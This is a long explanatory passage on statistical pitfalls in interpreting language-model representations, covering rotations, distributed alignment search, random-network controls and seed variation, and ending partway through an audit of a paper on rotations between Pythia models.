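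ICA removes the freedom to rotate only if at most one source is Gaussian. *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference* (2020) gives a similar condition for varimax, which recovers independent sources if they have more extreme values than a Gaussian distribution. In both cases, the order and signs of the axes remain arbitrary.

If a linear map turns one model's final vectors into another's, whitening both sets over the same texts leaves only a rotation between them. ICA then finds the same axes in both models, apart from order and sign, as long as its best solution is unique. Two models with identical probabilities therefore share these axes, even though the cosines between vectors may differ from one model to the other.

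Even a finite sample of Gaussian noise has a most non-Gaussian direction. Running ICA on Gaussian vectors with the same covariance as the model's vectors shows how non-Gaussian an axis would be by chance.

An axis can also be useful without being the one that generated the data. *Cheap and Powerful Tests for Supervised Subspaces* (2026) reports simulations with a second predictive direction planted at a chosen angle to the main one, using both GloVe vectors and random data. With 50 random seeds per setting, varimax's second axis matched the planted direction only slightly better than a random axis would have, but it still helped predict held-out data.

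### Do rotated word vectors mean more?

Park, Bak and Oh (2017), in *Rotated Word Vector Representations and their Interpretability*, applied varimax and related methods to 300-dimensional word2vec and GloVe vectors trained on English Wikipedia. To score an axis, they took the five words with the highest values and added an intruder, a word with a low value on that axis but a high value on another. They divided the intruder's average distance from the five words by the average distance among the five. A higher ratio means the top words have more in common.

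Varimax raised the ratio from 1.258 to 1.477 for word2vec and from 1.095 to 1.289 for GloVe. Parsimax, a variant of the same criterion, raised the word2vec ratio to 1.596. One original word2vec axis had "mining", "footballer" and "laps" among its top words, while a rotated axis had "twitter", "facebook" and "youtube". Scores on word similarity and analogies did not change after any orthogonal rotation, because these tests use only cosines, which orthogonal rotations preserve.

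Zobnin's paper contains a result that seems to contradict this. Zobnin scores axis k by adding up, over all pairs of words i and j,

w_ik w_jk (w_i · w_j),

which is large when similar words have similar values on that axis. Zobnin proves that the total over all axes is the same after any rotation. For example, two axes with scores of 81 and 1 would both score 41 after a 45-degree rotation. By this measure, a rotation can make some axes more interpretable only at the expense of others.

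Both results are correct because the scores measure different things. Zobnin's total depends only on second moments (averages of products of two coordinates), whereas the intruder test depends on the few most extreme words. A claim that a rotation made a model's axes more meaningful therefore needs a stated measure. Park and colleagues used distances between word vectors in place of human judges, so their scores also depend on cosine being a good measure of meaning.

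### Independent components across languages and models

Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2023), in *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA*, repeated the intruder test on another set of word2vec vectors. ICA scored 1.57, varimax 1.26 and PCA 1.13. Many of the ICA axes had clear themes, and a few of them together could describe a word. For example, "Ferrari" had high values on an axis for cars and another for Italian things.

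They then ran ICA separately on word vectors for seven languages, using 50,000 words per language, and used translations to match the axes afterwards. Axes for first names, ships, countries, plants and meals appeared in all seven. They also found matching axes between English word vectors and the language model BERT, and among five image models. Picking the best match for each axis would produce some agreement by chance, but the same procedure gave much weaker matches for principal components.

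To measure the agreement, the researchers translated each English word by finding the nearest word in each of five other languages. The table gives the percentage of correct translations before and after they randomly rotated and stretched each language's vectors.

| Method | Original vectors | Randomly transformed vectors |
|---|---|---|
| PCA, axes matched | 0.92 | 0.64 |
| ICA, axes matched | 19.48 | 18.60 |
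| Procrustes fit | 84.95 | 18.72 |
| Unrestricted linear map | 84.72 | 55.28 |

ICA's score barely changed after the transformation, as expected from the whitening argument, while the Procrustes fit lost most of its accuracy because a rotation can't undo stretching. ICA's 19 per cent is also far above chance for a vocabulary of 50,000 words, but on the original vectors the Procrustes fit translated more than four times as many words correctly as ICA did. Yamagiwa and colleagues seem to overstate the result when they call the axes nearly universal. The languages share some recognisable axes, but matching all 300 one by one loses most of the information that a fitted rotation keeps.

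### Training a rotation to match an algorithm

Distributed alignment search chooses a rotation by its effect on a network's behaviour. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced it to test whether a network follows a particular algorithm. In the paper's hand-built example, the network receives two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should answer "true" only if both are 1. Its hidden vector is the input rotated by 20 degrees, and it answers "true" if the two hidden coordinates sum to more than 1.8. The input (1, 1) gives (0.598, 1.282), which sums to 1.88, while (0, 1) gives (−0.342, 0.940), which sums to 0.60.

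The network stores the first input separately, but in a direction that mixes both hidden coordinates. If the first hidden coordinate stored the first input, copying it from the run on (1, 1) into the run on (0, 1) would change the answer to "true". The sum only reaches 0.598 + 0.940 = 1.54, so the answer remains "false". If we instead rotate both hidden vectors back by 20 degrees, copy the first coordinate and rotate forward again, the sum is 1.88 and the answer is "true".

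In a trained network, the right rotation is unknown. Distributed alignment search looks for it as follows:

1. Write down an algorithm with an intermediate value, such as "the first two objects are equal".
2. Run the network on a base input and a source input, and take the hidden vector from each run.
3. Rotate both vectors by R, replace the first k coordinates of the base vector with those of the source vector, and rotate back.
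4. Let the network finish, and compare its answer with the one the algorithm gives when its intermediate value comes from the source input.
5. Adjust R by gradient descent to make the answers agree, keeping the network's weights frozen.

If P keeps the first k coordinates and sets the rest to zero, the new hidden vector is

h_new = h_base + RᵀPR (h_source − h_base).

The effect depends on R only through RᵀPR, the projection onto the chosen subspace. Rotating the axes within that subspace does not change the effect, so the method can identify a subspace but not its axes. Specifying a k-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space takes k(d − k) numbers. With d = 768, that is 767 for a single direction and 131,072 for a 256-dimensional subspace. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) adds further freedom with a variant that also learns how many dimensions to swap.

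Interchange accuracy measures success as the share of swaps after which the network gives the algorithm's answer. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) explains that a perfect score for every intermediate value means every possible swap has the same effect in the network as in the algorithm.

Geiger and colleagues tested a small network with 16 neurons per layer. It received two pairs of objects and had to decide whether the pairs were alike, meaning that the objects were equal in both pairs or unequal in both. The table compares three algorithms. Guessing would score 0.50.

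| Algorithm | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work out both equalities, then compare them | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Work out only the first equality in advance | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Copy the first object | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.51 |

A search over groups of individual neurons reached only 0.60 for the first algorithm in layer 1, so the rotation found structure that was not visible along the neurons' axes. These scores are the best of three runs, measured on the inputs used to train the rotation. The first two algorithms score well because the second uses one of the first algorithm's intermediate values.

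The researchers also applied the method to untrained networks. Interchange accuracy stayed at chance in small networks but rose when the hidden layer was far wider than the 16-number input, because the search then had many more random directions to choose from.

A second experiment shows that a perfect score can be misleading. BERT had to predict whether one sentence implied another that differed by one word, such as "car" in place of "taxi". A subspace in layer 9 seemed to store whether the first word implied the second, with an accuracy of 1.00. But a second trained rotation split this subspace into parts that encoded the identities of the two words, with an accuracy of 0.98. BERT was storing both words there and had not yet computed the relation between them.

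### Swaps that work through a dormant path

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) argues that a successful swap can create a mechanism that the model doesn't normally use. The paper illustrates this with a network that copies a number x. The network's hidden vector is (x, 0, x), and its output is 0 times the first coordinate, plus 2 times the second, plus the third. The first coordinate varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, while the second could affect the output but is always zero.

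Suppose the base is x = 1, the source is x = 5, and we swap along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2. The difference between the hidden vectors is (4, 0, 4), and its projection onto this direction is (2, 2, 0). Adding the projection to the base vector gives (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The swap succeeds completely, although the network normally sends x through the third coordinate, because it moves information from the disconnected first coordinate into the dormant second one.

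In GPT-2 small, each MLP has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream with 768 coordinates, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity have no effect on the MLP's output.

Makelov and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on sentences such as "Anna met Tom at the station, and Tom handed the ticket to", which should end with "Anna". Earlier research had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 pass on the order of the names to later heads, and that the MLP in layer 8 contributes little. Makelov's team trained one direction in that MLP and another in the residual stream after it, each to carry the order of the names. The first three rows of the table show how much each swap reduced the gap between the logits of the right and wrong names. When the reduction is above 100 per cent, the model prefers the wrong name on average, which was the aim.

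| Swap | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Trained direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole vector | −8% | 123.6% |
| Answers changed by the trained direction | 4.2% | 74.8% |

For the residual stream, which has no fully disconnected directions, the researchers removed the part of the direction that three important later heads don't read. This made little difference, whereas the MLP direction lost most of its effect without its disconnected part. The test sentences used new names, objects and wording, so the MLP result was not simple overfitting. The researchers also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. They recommend searching in the residual stream and checking separately how the model uses any direction found there.

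### The reply to the illusion argument

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They say these directions reflect how a network really spreads information over its neurons, and that a useful direction will often have a disconnected part. In the copying network, even the third coordinate, which Makelov and colleagues treat as the genuine path, has one. When Wu and colleagues remove that part, the swap raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, when it should reach 5.

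This calculation depends on how the direction is scaled. Removing the disconnected part shortens it, and Wu and colleagues don't restore its length to 1. If they did, the swap would give exactly 5, but so would a swap along the supposedly illusory direction after the same treatment. The test can't distinguish the two directions in this network, where only one direction affects the output. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial here, since rotating the hidden coordinates can exchange the two directions' roles. In GPT-2, they instead base the distinction on the boundaries between components, because calling the MLP direction genuine would require mixing the MLP's activity with the residual stream.

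Wu and colleagues' other objections concern the evidence from GPT-2. They obtained similar interchange accuracies, about 4 per cent in the MLP and 70 per cent in the residual stream, and interpret the MLP result as a failure to find anything. The logit measure can also exaggerate a small effect. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit gap halves but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues anticipated this objection, arguing that several components often share a signal, so three effects of about 50 per cent could together change the answer.

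Makelov and colleagues also found directions that changed GPT-2 XL's answers to factual questions, for example from Paris to Rome for the location of the Eiffel Tower. Wu and colleagues point out that Makelov's team trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Such a direction only has to make the model give the other fact's answer, and probably wouldn't work for any other pair.

The two groups disagree more about what to call the results than about the results themselves. Both sets of experiments support the direction in the residual stream. The random-weight result makes it hard to believe that training put a meaningful signal in the MLP direction. It also shows that success on new sentences doesn't establish how a model normally works.

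### Maps flexible enough to fit any algorithm

A rotation can only change the axes used to describe a hidden vector. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes a broader version of the method that allows any learnable, invertible map. If the map is nonlinear, it can perform calculations of its own.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, with no limit on the map, any algorithm that solves a task fits any network that solves it, under fairly weak conditions. The main conditions are that different inputs always give different hidden vectors and that every layer can produce every answer. Because the hidden vector then identifies the input, a sufficiently complex map can compute the algorithm's intermediate value itself. After a swap, it can choose a hidden vector that leads to the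 required answer. The map can therefore get a perfect score whatever method the network uses.

The proof doesn't show that training would find such a map, so Sutter and colleagues tested whether it would. They repeated the equality experiment with rotations and with more flexible maps, which were reversible neural networks. With rotations, accuracy was much lower in the third layer than in the first, as Geiger and colleagues had found. With the flexible maps, it was nearly perfect in every layer for both algorithms that use equalities. A flexible map also reached more than 80 per cent accuracy on an untrained network.

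They then used the name task with Pythia models of 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only models with at least 160 million parameters learned the task, but flexible maps reached 100 per cent on untrained models of every size. The largest model began to learn the task at about training step 3,000, yet an eight-layer map fitted the algorithm almost perfectly at every stage. Rotations followed the model's ability much more closely, though they sometimes scored higher than the model did.

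The flexible maps failed when the test used names that had not appeared in their training data. They also never fitted the algorithm that copies the first object, staying at about 50 per cent, apparently because they were still too small. A low score can therefore reflect the map's limits as well as the network's.

### Matching the tests to the freedom of the search

The evidence supports running more tests on a result when the search that found it had more freedom. It is especially useful to test the result on new inputs, against rival algorithms, and on networks that can't implement the algorithm. These tests catch different mistakes, as the table shows.

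| Finding | New inputs | Rival algorithms | Networks that can't implement the algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two equalities in a small network, found with a rotation | Similar pattern when Sutter and colleagues repeated the test | Copying the first object scored near chance | Small untrained networks stayed at chance |
| Implication between words in BERT, found with a rotation | Not reported | Storing the two words explained the result | Not reported |
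| Order of names in GPT-2's MLP, found with a rotation | Effect remained | Not reported | Effect remained with random MLP weights |
| Order of names in Pythia, found with a flexible map | Failed on new names | Not reported | Perfect score on untrained models |

New inputs should differ in the details that a search could memorise. For the name task, this means new names and sentence patterns, not just new combinations of old ones. Rival algorithms should give the same answers as the proposed one on ordinary inputs but use different intermediate values. When testing an untrained network, the researcher should repeat the whole search, because a rotation trained on another network would probably fail anyway.

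## Designing controls and repetitions that expose arbitrary choices

A test of a finding is more convincing if the researcher chose it before seeing the result. Otherwise it is easy to settle, without meaning to, on a measurement that the finding happens to pass. A study of a model's vectors can guard against this by following a fixed order of work:

1. Write down the claim, including which models it covers.
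2. List the symmetries of those models.
3. Choose a measurement that the symmetries leave unchanged.
4. Fix the threshold that will count as success.
5. Run controls where the claimed structure must be absent, and others where it must be present.
6. Repeat the analysis on models trained from other seeds.
7. Word the conclusion to cover only what the controls and repetitions tested.

A researcher might test the claim that 70-million-parameter models of a certain design give the names of the months similar embeddings. Rotating the residual stream leaves these models' outputs the same, so the researcher measures cosines instead of coordinates, after subtracting the average embedding. For comparison, they draw 200 groups of twelve other words that are about as common as the months. They might count the claim as supported if the months have a higher average cosine than the median group in at least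 eight of nine models. If the seed alone decided which was higher, like a coin toss, this would happen about 2 per cent of the time.

A useful control removes the claimed structure but keeps whatever else could explain the result. An untrained model would therefore be a poor substitute for the comparison words. Its embeddings are unrelated random vectors, so any structure from training would stand out against them, even if it only separated common tokens from rare ones. Adding a weak cluster to a copy of the embeddings tests whether the analysis can detect one. If it misses that cluster, failing to find one among the months is only weak evidence that none exists.

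Researchers with no hypothesis yet can explore first, as long as they test what they find on other models. If they have ten models of the same design trained from different seeds, they can look for patterns in one and test them on the other nine. McCann's study of Pythia models, examined in the next section, used thresholds set in advance.

### Relabelling a model and repeating the analysis

The relabelling audit checks whether a finding depends on the numbering and signs of a model's coordinates:

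1. Draw a random symmetry of the stored model and apply it to all the weights. For an RMSNorm model that keeps its gains, this is a signed permutation.
2. Run both copies on the same texts and check that their outputs differ only by rounding error.
3. Repeat the whole analysis on the relabelled copy.
4. Compare the two findings as they stand.
5. Translate the second finding back into the old labels and compare again.

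*Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (Sweeney, 2026) audited steering vectors for sentiment, refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in TinyLlama. After the vectors were mapped into a copy of the model with relabelled coordinates, their effects matched those of the originals with an average error below 0.00003. Before mapping, the lists of their ten largest coordinates shared an average of only 0 to 0.05 entries. Copying a list to the relabelled model was therefore no better than picking coordinates at random, since two random lists of ten from 2,048 coordinates would share an average of 100/2,048, or about 0.05, entries.

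If the outputs change at step 2, the symmetry is wrong for this architecture or the code has a mistake. If the finding changes but maps back to the original, only its labels were arbitrary. If it doesn't map back, it depends on something else in the analysis. For a sparse autoencoder, this could be the random starting weights, so it helps to train it twice on the original model, with different starting weights, to see how much the features vary without the transformation. A cosine should stay the same without any mapping, but if a list of coordinates stays the same, the program probably loaded the wrong file.

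A relabelling control has to act on the components the claim is about. To audit a method that locates facts in BERT's neurons, Sweeney reordered the neurons, because relabelling the residual stream would not have affected them.

A stricter audit is to fold the gains into the weights and then apply a random rotation. A direction found in the rotated copy still maps back to a direction in the original model, but a list of ten coordinates maps back to ten directions that generally mix all the original coordinates. Sweeney proves that signed permutations are the only rotations that always turn an edit of selected coordinates into another edit of selected coordinates. Testing on a rotated copy therefore separates claims about directions from claims about particular coordinates.

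Passing the audit doesn't show that a finding is real, because any analysis that treats all coordinates alike will pass. For example, the ten largest coordinates of a random vector would map back perfectly. Testing whether training produced the finding requires a comparison with a network that didn't have that training.

### Running the analysis on an untrained network

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and ran a standard analysis. Parts of its brain appeared to respond to the people's emotions, because the analysis tested many points without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses "dead salmon" to describe any analysis that finds an explanation in a system that can't contain one.

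Testing 512 coordinates at the 5 per cent level gives about 26 false positives on average if none has a real effect. This is the multiple-comparisons problem that made a dead salmon appear to show brain activity in an fMRI study. A researcher can correct for it by recording the highest score over all 512 coordinates in each control run and comparing the real model's highest score with those.

Correcting for many tests isn't always enough. The paper trained linear probes on BERT's internal vectors to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. The probes did far better than guessing at every layer, but at no layer did they do significantly better than probes trained on the same layer in 100 copies of BERT with new random weights. A random network still gives each word a consistent vector, so a probe can learn which words appear in positive reviews. Sentiment can therefore be read from BERT's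 vectors, but these results don't show that training put it there.

Which weights to randomise depends on the claim being tested. In another test, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the vectors of Pythia-160m. Probes on the embeddings alone explained about 45 per cent of the variation. When the trained embeddings were kept and every later layer was randomised, the figure fell to 38 per cent by the last layer, whereas with the trained layers it rose slightly. Most of the geographic information was therefore already in the embeddings. If the control had randomised the embeddings too, the layers would have seemed to add information that they only passed on.

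Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this control to sparse autoencoders. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. For 100 features from each autoencoder, a language model described what the feature responded to, then used that description to judge whether highlighted tokens in other examples activated the feature.

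In the largest model, features from the random copies got about the same description scores as features from the trained model. Scores fell close to chance only when each token got a new random vector every time it appeared. This suggests that the method gives high scores to features tied to particular tokens, which are easy to describe and check. Consistent with this, features from the random copies responded mostly to one or a few tokens. The trained model's features covered more tokens in later layers, a difference that the description scores did not show.

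The gap in scores was wider in small models such as Pythia-70m, so description scores are more informative there. Heap and colleagues conclude only that a high average score isn't enough, not that sparse autoencoders fail on trained models. The type of random network also matters. By several measures, copies with random weights as large as the trained ones resembled the trained model more closely than Pythia's actual starting weights did, so they make a harder test. The flexible alignment maps that fitted untrained models perfectly would also have failed such a test.

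### Condensation before training

Comparing a model with its own starting weights can also correct a claim about what training does. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Dispersion Loss Counteracts Embedding Condensation and Improves Generalization in Small Language Models*, studied how the internal vectors within a text become more nearly parallel from layer to layer. They call this embedding condensation, although it concerns the vectors after each layer, not the embedding matrix. It is severe in GPT-2 small and much weaker in GPT-2 XL. To check whether size was responsible, they trained four models that differed only in MLP width, and the wider ones condensed less.

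Condensation in small models may come from their random initial weights rather than from training. When Liu and colleagues examined saved stages of an OLMo model, condensation was strongest before training began, and training reversed it. That model has 7 billion parameters, so it is only indirect evidence about small ones. However, theoretical work predicts condensation in transformers with random attention weights, which makes the same explanation plausible for small models.

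The summary score, the rank correlation between a layer's depth and its average cosine, shows whether cosines rise with depth but not how high they get. A cosine can also be high only because the vectors share one large coordinate. If two vectors each have 767 coordinates of 1 or −1 with random signs and a last coordinate of 100, their cosine is about 0.93, even though the other coordinates are unrelated. Repeating the measurement after subtracting the average vector would show whether a shared component like this explains the high cosines.

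### Counting training runs

For a claim about models of a certain design, the independent unit is the training run. Measuring 50,000 tokens can describe one trained model very precisely, but it provides little information about another model trained with the same design. Comparing runs in pairs doesn't increase the number of independent units. Nine seeds give 36 pairs but only nine independent models, and each model appears in eight of the pairs.

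To see how much this matters, suppose the similarity score of runs i and j is

s_ij = μ + a_i + a_j + e_ij,

where μ is the overall average, a_i is the effect of run i and e_ij is noise specific to the pair. If σ_a² and σ_e² are the variances of these two effects, the average over all pairs of n runs has variance

4σ_a²/n + 2σ_e²/(n(n − 1)).

Nine runs give 36 pairs. Averaging over them reduces the pair noise as much as averaging 36 independent measurements would, but it reduces the run effects less. If all the variation comes from the runs, treating the pairs as independent gives a standard error only about a third as large as it should be. It is better to resample whole runs, or to leave out each run in turn, along with its eight pairs, and see how far the average moves.

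Sweeney calls the 18 pairs in one experiment "dependent" because they share nine fine-tuning runs, with three seeds on each of three datasets. The experiment tracked coordinates through training by matching successive checkpoints. In one Llama run, two bad matches spoiled everything after them, and by step 1,500 the method recovered only 0.3 per cent of the coordinates. That run belonged to four of the 18 pairs, so one failure could lower more than a fifth of the scores.

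Public models with different names may also be related. Sweeney matched the coordinates of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with those of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and every coordinate matched the one with the same number, because the first model descends from the second. For Qwen2-1.5B, which comes from a separate training run, only 0.2 per cent of coordinates matched the one with the same number. Matching coordinates is a quick way to find out whether two models share an ancestor.

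### What ten seeds show

The ten Pythia seeds at each of five sizes give an idea of how much variation to expect. van der Wal and colleagues trained probes on these models for seven tasks, including parts of speech, names and sentiment. Scores changed in much the same way during training for every seed, and the patterns were highly correlated across model sizes. The information a linear probe can recover from these models is therefore fairly stable.

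Agreement between seeds isn't always a sign of shared knowledge. On the multiple-choice tests, agreement on individual answers peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000, when the models still performed poorly, and fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that the models first defaulted to the same wrong answers.

Two of the ten training runs of the 410-million-parameter model were outliers, with sudden jumps in loss and unusually low accuracy. A random sample of three of the ten runs has a 53 per cent chance of including at least one outlier. The outliers' weight statistics diverged from those of the other runs long before their accuracy fell. Researchers should therefore decide beforehand how to treat failed runs, based on the training loss rather than the finding itself.

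The runs show the combined effect of the starting weights, the order of the text and the packing of documents into training sequences, but not which matters most. To separate these effects, a researcher would have to combine several sets of starting weights with several orderings of the data.

### Varying the training settings

New seeds can't expose a mistake that comes from settings shared by every run. In small Pythia models, predictions get worse late in training, and the effective rank of the unembedding falls at the same time. Earlier studies blamed the low rank. If σ₁ to σ_d are the singular values of the unembedding and p_k is σ_k divided by their sum, then

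effective rank = exp(−Σ p_k log p_k).

Four equal singular values give an effective rank of 4, while values of 8, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 give about 2.

In *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained 108 small models in the style of OLMo, an open model family, with 4 to 75 million parameters, not counting embeddings. They varied the amount of training text, the batch size (how much text each update uses), the weight decay and the learning rate.

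Models with a higher effective rank tended to predict better, but there were many exceptions. Among models with 28 million parameters and a loss near 5, the effective rank varied from about 40 to 80 per cent of its maximum. Small batches and weak weight decay both lowered the rank, yet the smallest models predicted best with weak weight decay. Very large batches kept the rank high but made predictions slightly worse.

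The most direct test used a 14-million-parameter model with the same configuration as Pythia-14m, except that attention and the MLP ran in sequence instead of in parallel. Neither its rank nor its predictions collapsed. When the researchers trained a second version on less text with a small batch size, its rank fell well below the first version's, but its loss still didn't rise.

Low rank alone therefore doesn't cause the decline. It could still play a part in Pythia-14m, where the rank dropped suddenly instead of gradually. The seed was not varied, so the trends across many models are firmer evidence than this comparison of a few. Rank remains useful for other purposes. Some of the smallest models predicted well despite a very low rank, but did badly after Kulkarni and colleagues compressed their weights.

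Because stretching can change the effective rank, an analyst comparing model families should fold the final gains into the unembedding first.

### Explanations as estimates

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that researchers should treat every explanation of a model as a statistical estimate, with a stated uncertainty and alternatives to rule out. They should say which questions the explanation must answer, which kinds of explanation they allow and how they measure errors. An explanation is identifiable if it is the only allowed one with the smallest error, up to accepted symmetries. If several tie, the paper recommends reporting all of them.

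The paper describes a network that copies an input X, either 0 or 1, to two internal nodes, A and B, and outputs 1 if either node is 1. The output could be explained as following A alone or B alone. Both explanations predict every ordinary output correctly, and neither is simpler than the other. Distinguishing them from the full explanation, which includes both nodes, requires an intervention. If A is set to 0, the first explanation predicts an output of 0, but the network still outputs X through B. Checking fewer predictions can't resolve a tie, because it only makes explanations easier to fit.

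In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues found many such ties in a network trained to decide whether exactly one of two inputs was true. The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could check every possible subnetwork. Many could do the task perfectly alone, and a single subnetwork had several valid interpretations. They also tested two algorithms by swapping internal values between inputs, and each got perfect scores at several places in the network. A larger network might have fewer ties, but it also has far more candidates to check.

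They also consider the reply that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it helps someone predict or change what a model does. This is persuasive when the explanation has a definite use. For example, A alone is enough to predict the copying network's ordinary outputs, but disabling A won't stop the network from outputting 1, because B still works. A researcher who takes this view still has to test the explanation for its intended use, and compare any intervention with random ones of the same size.

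The last column of the table applies only if the finding passed the control, except for the claims about condensation and rank, where it is based on the published results.

| Claim | Arbitrary choice that could produce it | Control | Wording the control permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| These ten coordinates control sentiment | Numbering and signs of the coordinates | Relabel the model, repeat the analysis and map back | These coordinates of this stored copy have the largest values in a direction that changes sentiment |
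| Coordinate 17 tracks tense | Searching many coordinates for the best one | Repeat the search in randomly rotated copies | One axis of this model tracks tense better than the best axis of the rotated copies |
| Two models share a geometry | Freedom to choose the best rotation | Test on held-out tokens and compare with shuffled pairs | A rotation aligns these two models better than chance on new tokens |
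| The autoencoder found concepts that the model learned | Structure already in the text and tokens | Train autoencoders on copies with random weights | The trained model's features cover more tokens than those of the random copies |
| The later layers work out where places are | Information already in the embeddings | Keep the embeddings and randomise the layers | The layers add a stated amount to what the embeddings contain |
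| Training makes the internal vectors collapse | Starting weights | Measure the same model before training | In the OLMo model tested, the tendency was strongest before training |
| Low unembedding rank makes small models worse | Batch size, weight decay and architecture | Vary each setting and compare matched models | Low rank and worse predictions occurred together in Pythia-14m |
| Models of this design are similar, based on 36 pairs | One unusual run | Leave out each run with all its pairs | The nine runs were similar on average, and no single run accounts for the result |
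| This part of the network produces the behaviour | Choosing one of several redundant routes | Disable each route separately | This part is sufficient, and the other routes tested cannot replace it |

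## Auditing a published result: rotations between independently trained Pythia models

In May 2026, McCann, an independent researcher, published a paper claiming that transformers that differ only in their seed compute the same function in coordinates that differ by a uniformly random rotation. The paper also claims that fitting this rotation lets tools built for one model work on another. These are strong claims, and checking them uses most of the methods described so far. They are unusually easy to audit because the Pythia models and the paper's code are public, and the paper reports its failed tests in detail.

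### The study and its main numbers

McCann started with ten copies of the small bracket-matching model from the opening section. At each position, the model outputs the current bracket, the nesting depth and whether the string is still valid. Five of the copies shared their input and output weights, and the other five were fully independent. McCann then compared eight seeds of Pythia-70m with a ninth at seven points in the residual stream.

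The main tool was the sparse autoencoder. Its encoder determines which features are active in a vector, and its decoder stores one direction per feature and rebuilds the vector by adding up the active features' directions. McCann trained a separate autoencoder for each model, with 4,096 features for Pythia, and scored it by explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for always predicting the average vector.

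| Measurement | Bracket model, shared input and output weights | Pythia-70m |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance on another seed's vectors | Negative at every internal point, as low as −6.56 | −2.11 to 0.75 |
| The same after one fitted rotation | 0.976 to 0.990 | 0.85 to 0.99 |
| Distance of the rotation from the identity | 9.4 to 10.7 | 31.99 on average |
| Distance expected for a uniformly random rotation | 11.31 | 32.00 |
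| Average cosine between matched decoder directions | 0.89 | 0.91 to 0.93 |
| Correlation of feature activity before the rotation | 0.03 to 0.51 | 0.01 to 0.08 |
| Correlation of feature activity after the rotation | 0.27 to 0.74 | 0.25 to 0.44 |

The lowest score, −6.56, comes from an autoencoder larger than the others. The decoder cosines are for the later points in the bracket model and the intermediate layers of Pythia.

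McCann fixed four numerical thresholds for the bracket model before the analysis and reported the results that missed them. The Pythia results had no comparable threshold to meet, because the rotation hypothesis came afterwards, as an explanation of why the copies had failed. In the LessWrong post *Features of SAEs are universal*, McCann asks readers to look hardest at the claim that the rotation is uniformly random.

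### Testing the claim of uniform randomness

When the architecture and optimizer favour no direction, we should expect a uniformly random rotation from the random starting weights alone. Pythia's separate gains and Adam do favour the stored axes, so a careful measurement could have been informative. But the paper's checks can't distinguish a uniformly random rotation from many others.

The first check is the distance from the identity, the rotation that changes nothing. For a rotation R of 512 coordinates,

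distance² = 1,024 − 2 tr R,

where the trace, tr R, is the sum of the entries on R's diagonal. Any rotation with a trace of 0 has a distance of exactly 32, however orderly it is. The average of 31.99 means only that the typical trace was about 0.3.

A trace near zero was almost certain in any case. Suppose an orthogonal matrix Q relates two models' coordinates. The numbering of coordinates is arbitrary, even with Adam and LayerNorm, so every reordered version of Q is equally likely. For any Q, the trace over all reorderings has a mean between −1 and 1 and a standard deviation of at most about 1. The distance would therefore nearly always fall within about 0.1 of 32, even if the two models' coordinates matched one to one in a shuffled order.

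The bracket model's results also look different when distances are converted to traces. McCann describes the distances as close to the prediction of 11.31, but for the copies with shared weights they correspond to traces between about 7 and 20. The trace of a uniformly random rotation averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1. McCann reasonably attributes the shortfall in distance to the shared weights, but the fully independent copies also have traces of up to 5.7. A likely cause is the six-dimensional position signal, which is the same in every copy. If the best rotation leaves those six dimensions in place, they add about 6 to the trace.

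The second check uses eigenvalues. A rotation splits the space into planes and turns each plane by its own angle, and the eigenvalues give these angles. McCann pooled 28,672 eigenvalues from 56 fitted rotations and compared them with the eigenvalues of simulated random rotations. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, gave a gap of 0.0027 and a p-value of 1.000. In both sets, the angles were spread almost evenly around the circle.

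A non-random rotation can also have evenly spread angles. For example, a signed cyclic shift moves every coordinate one place along and brings the last one back to the front with its sign reversed. With four coordinates, it turns (a, b, c, d) into (−d, a, b, c). Applying it four times reverses every sign, and its angles are 45, 135, 225 and 315 degrees.

The same shift on 512 coordinates moves every coordinate, so its trace is 0 and its distance from the identity is exactly 32. Its angles are 0.7 degrees apart around the circle. They differ from a perfectly even spread by about 0.001, which is less than for any of the fitted rotations. If this one fixed shift related every pair of Pythia models, the results would pass both checks.

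McCann considered one structured alternative, that the rotation is a permutation. The nearest permutation was about 29.6 away, roughly the distance expected for a random matrix. This check would detect the signed shift S as written, because S is only 2 away from an ordinary shift, which is a permutation. But we can write S in another basis as CSCᵀ, where C is a fixed rotation. The trace and the angles stay the same, and for almost any C the new matrix is not close to a permutation, so it passes all three checks.

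### Why a p-value of 1.000 is a warning

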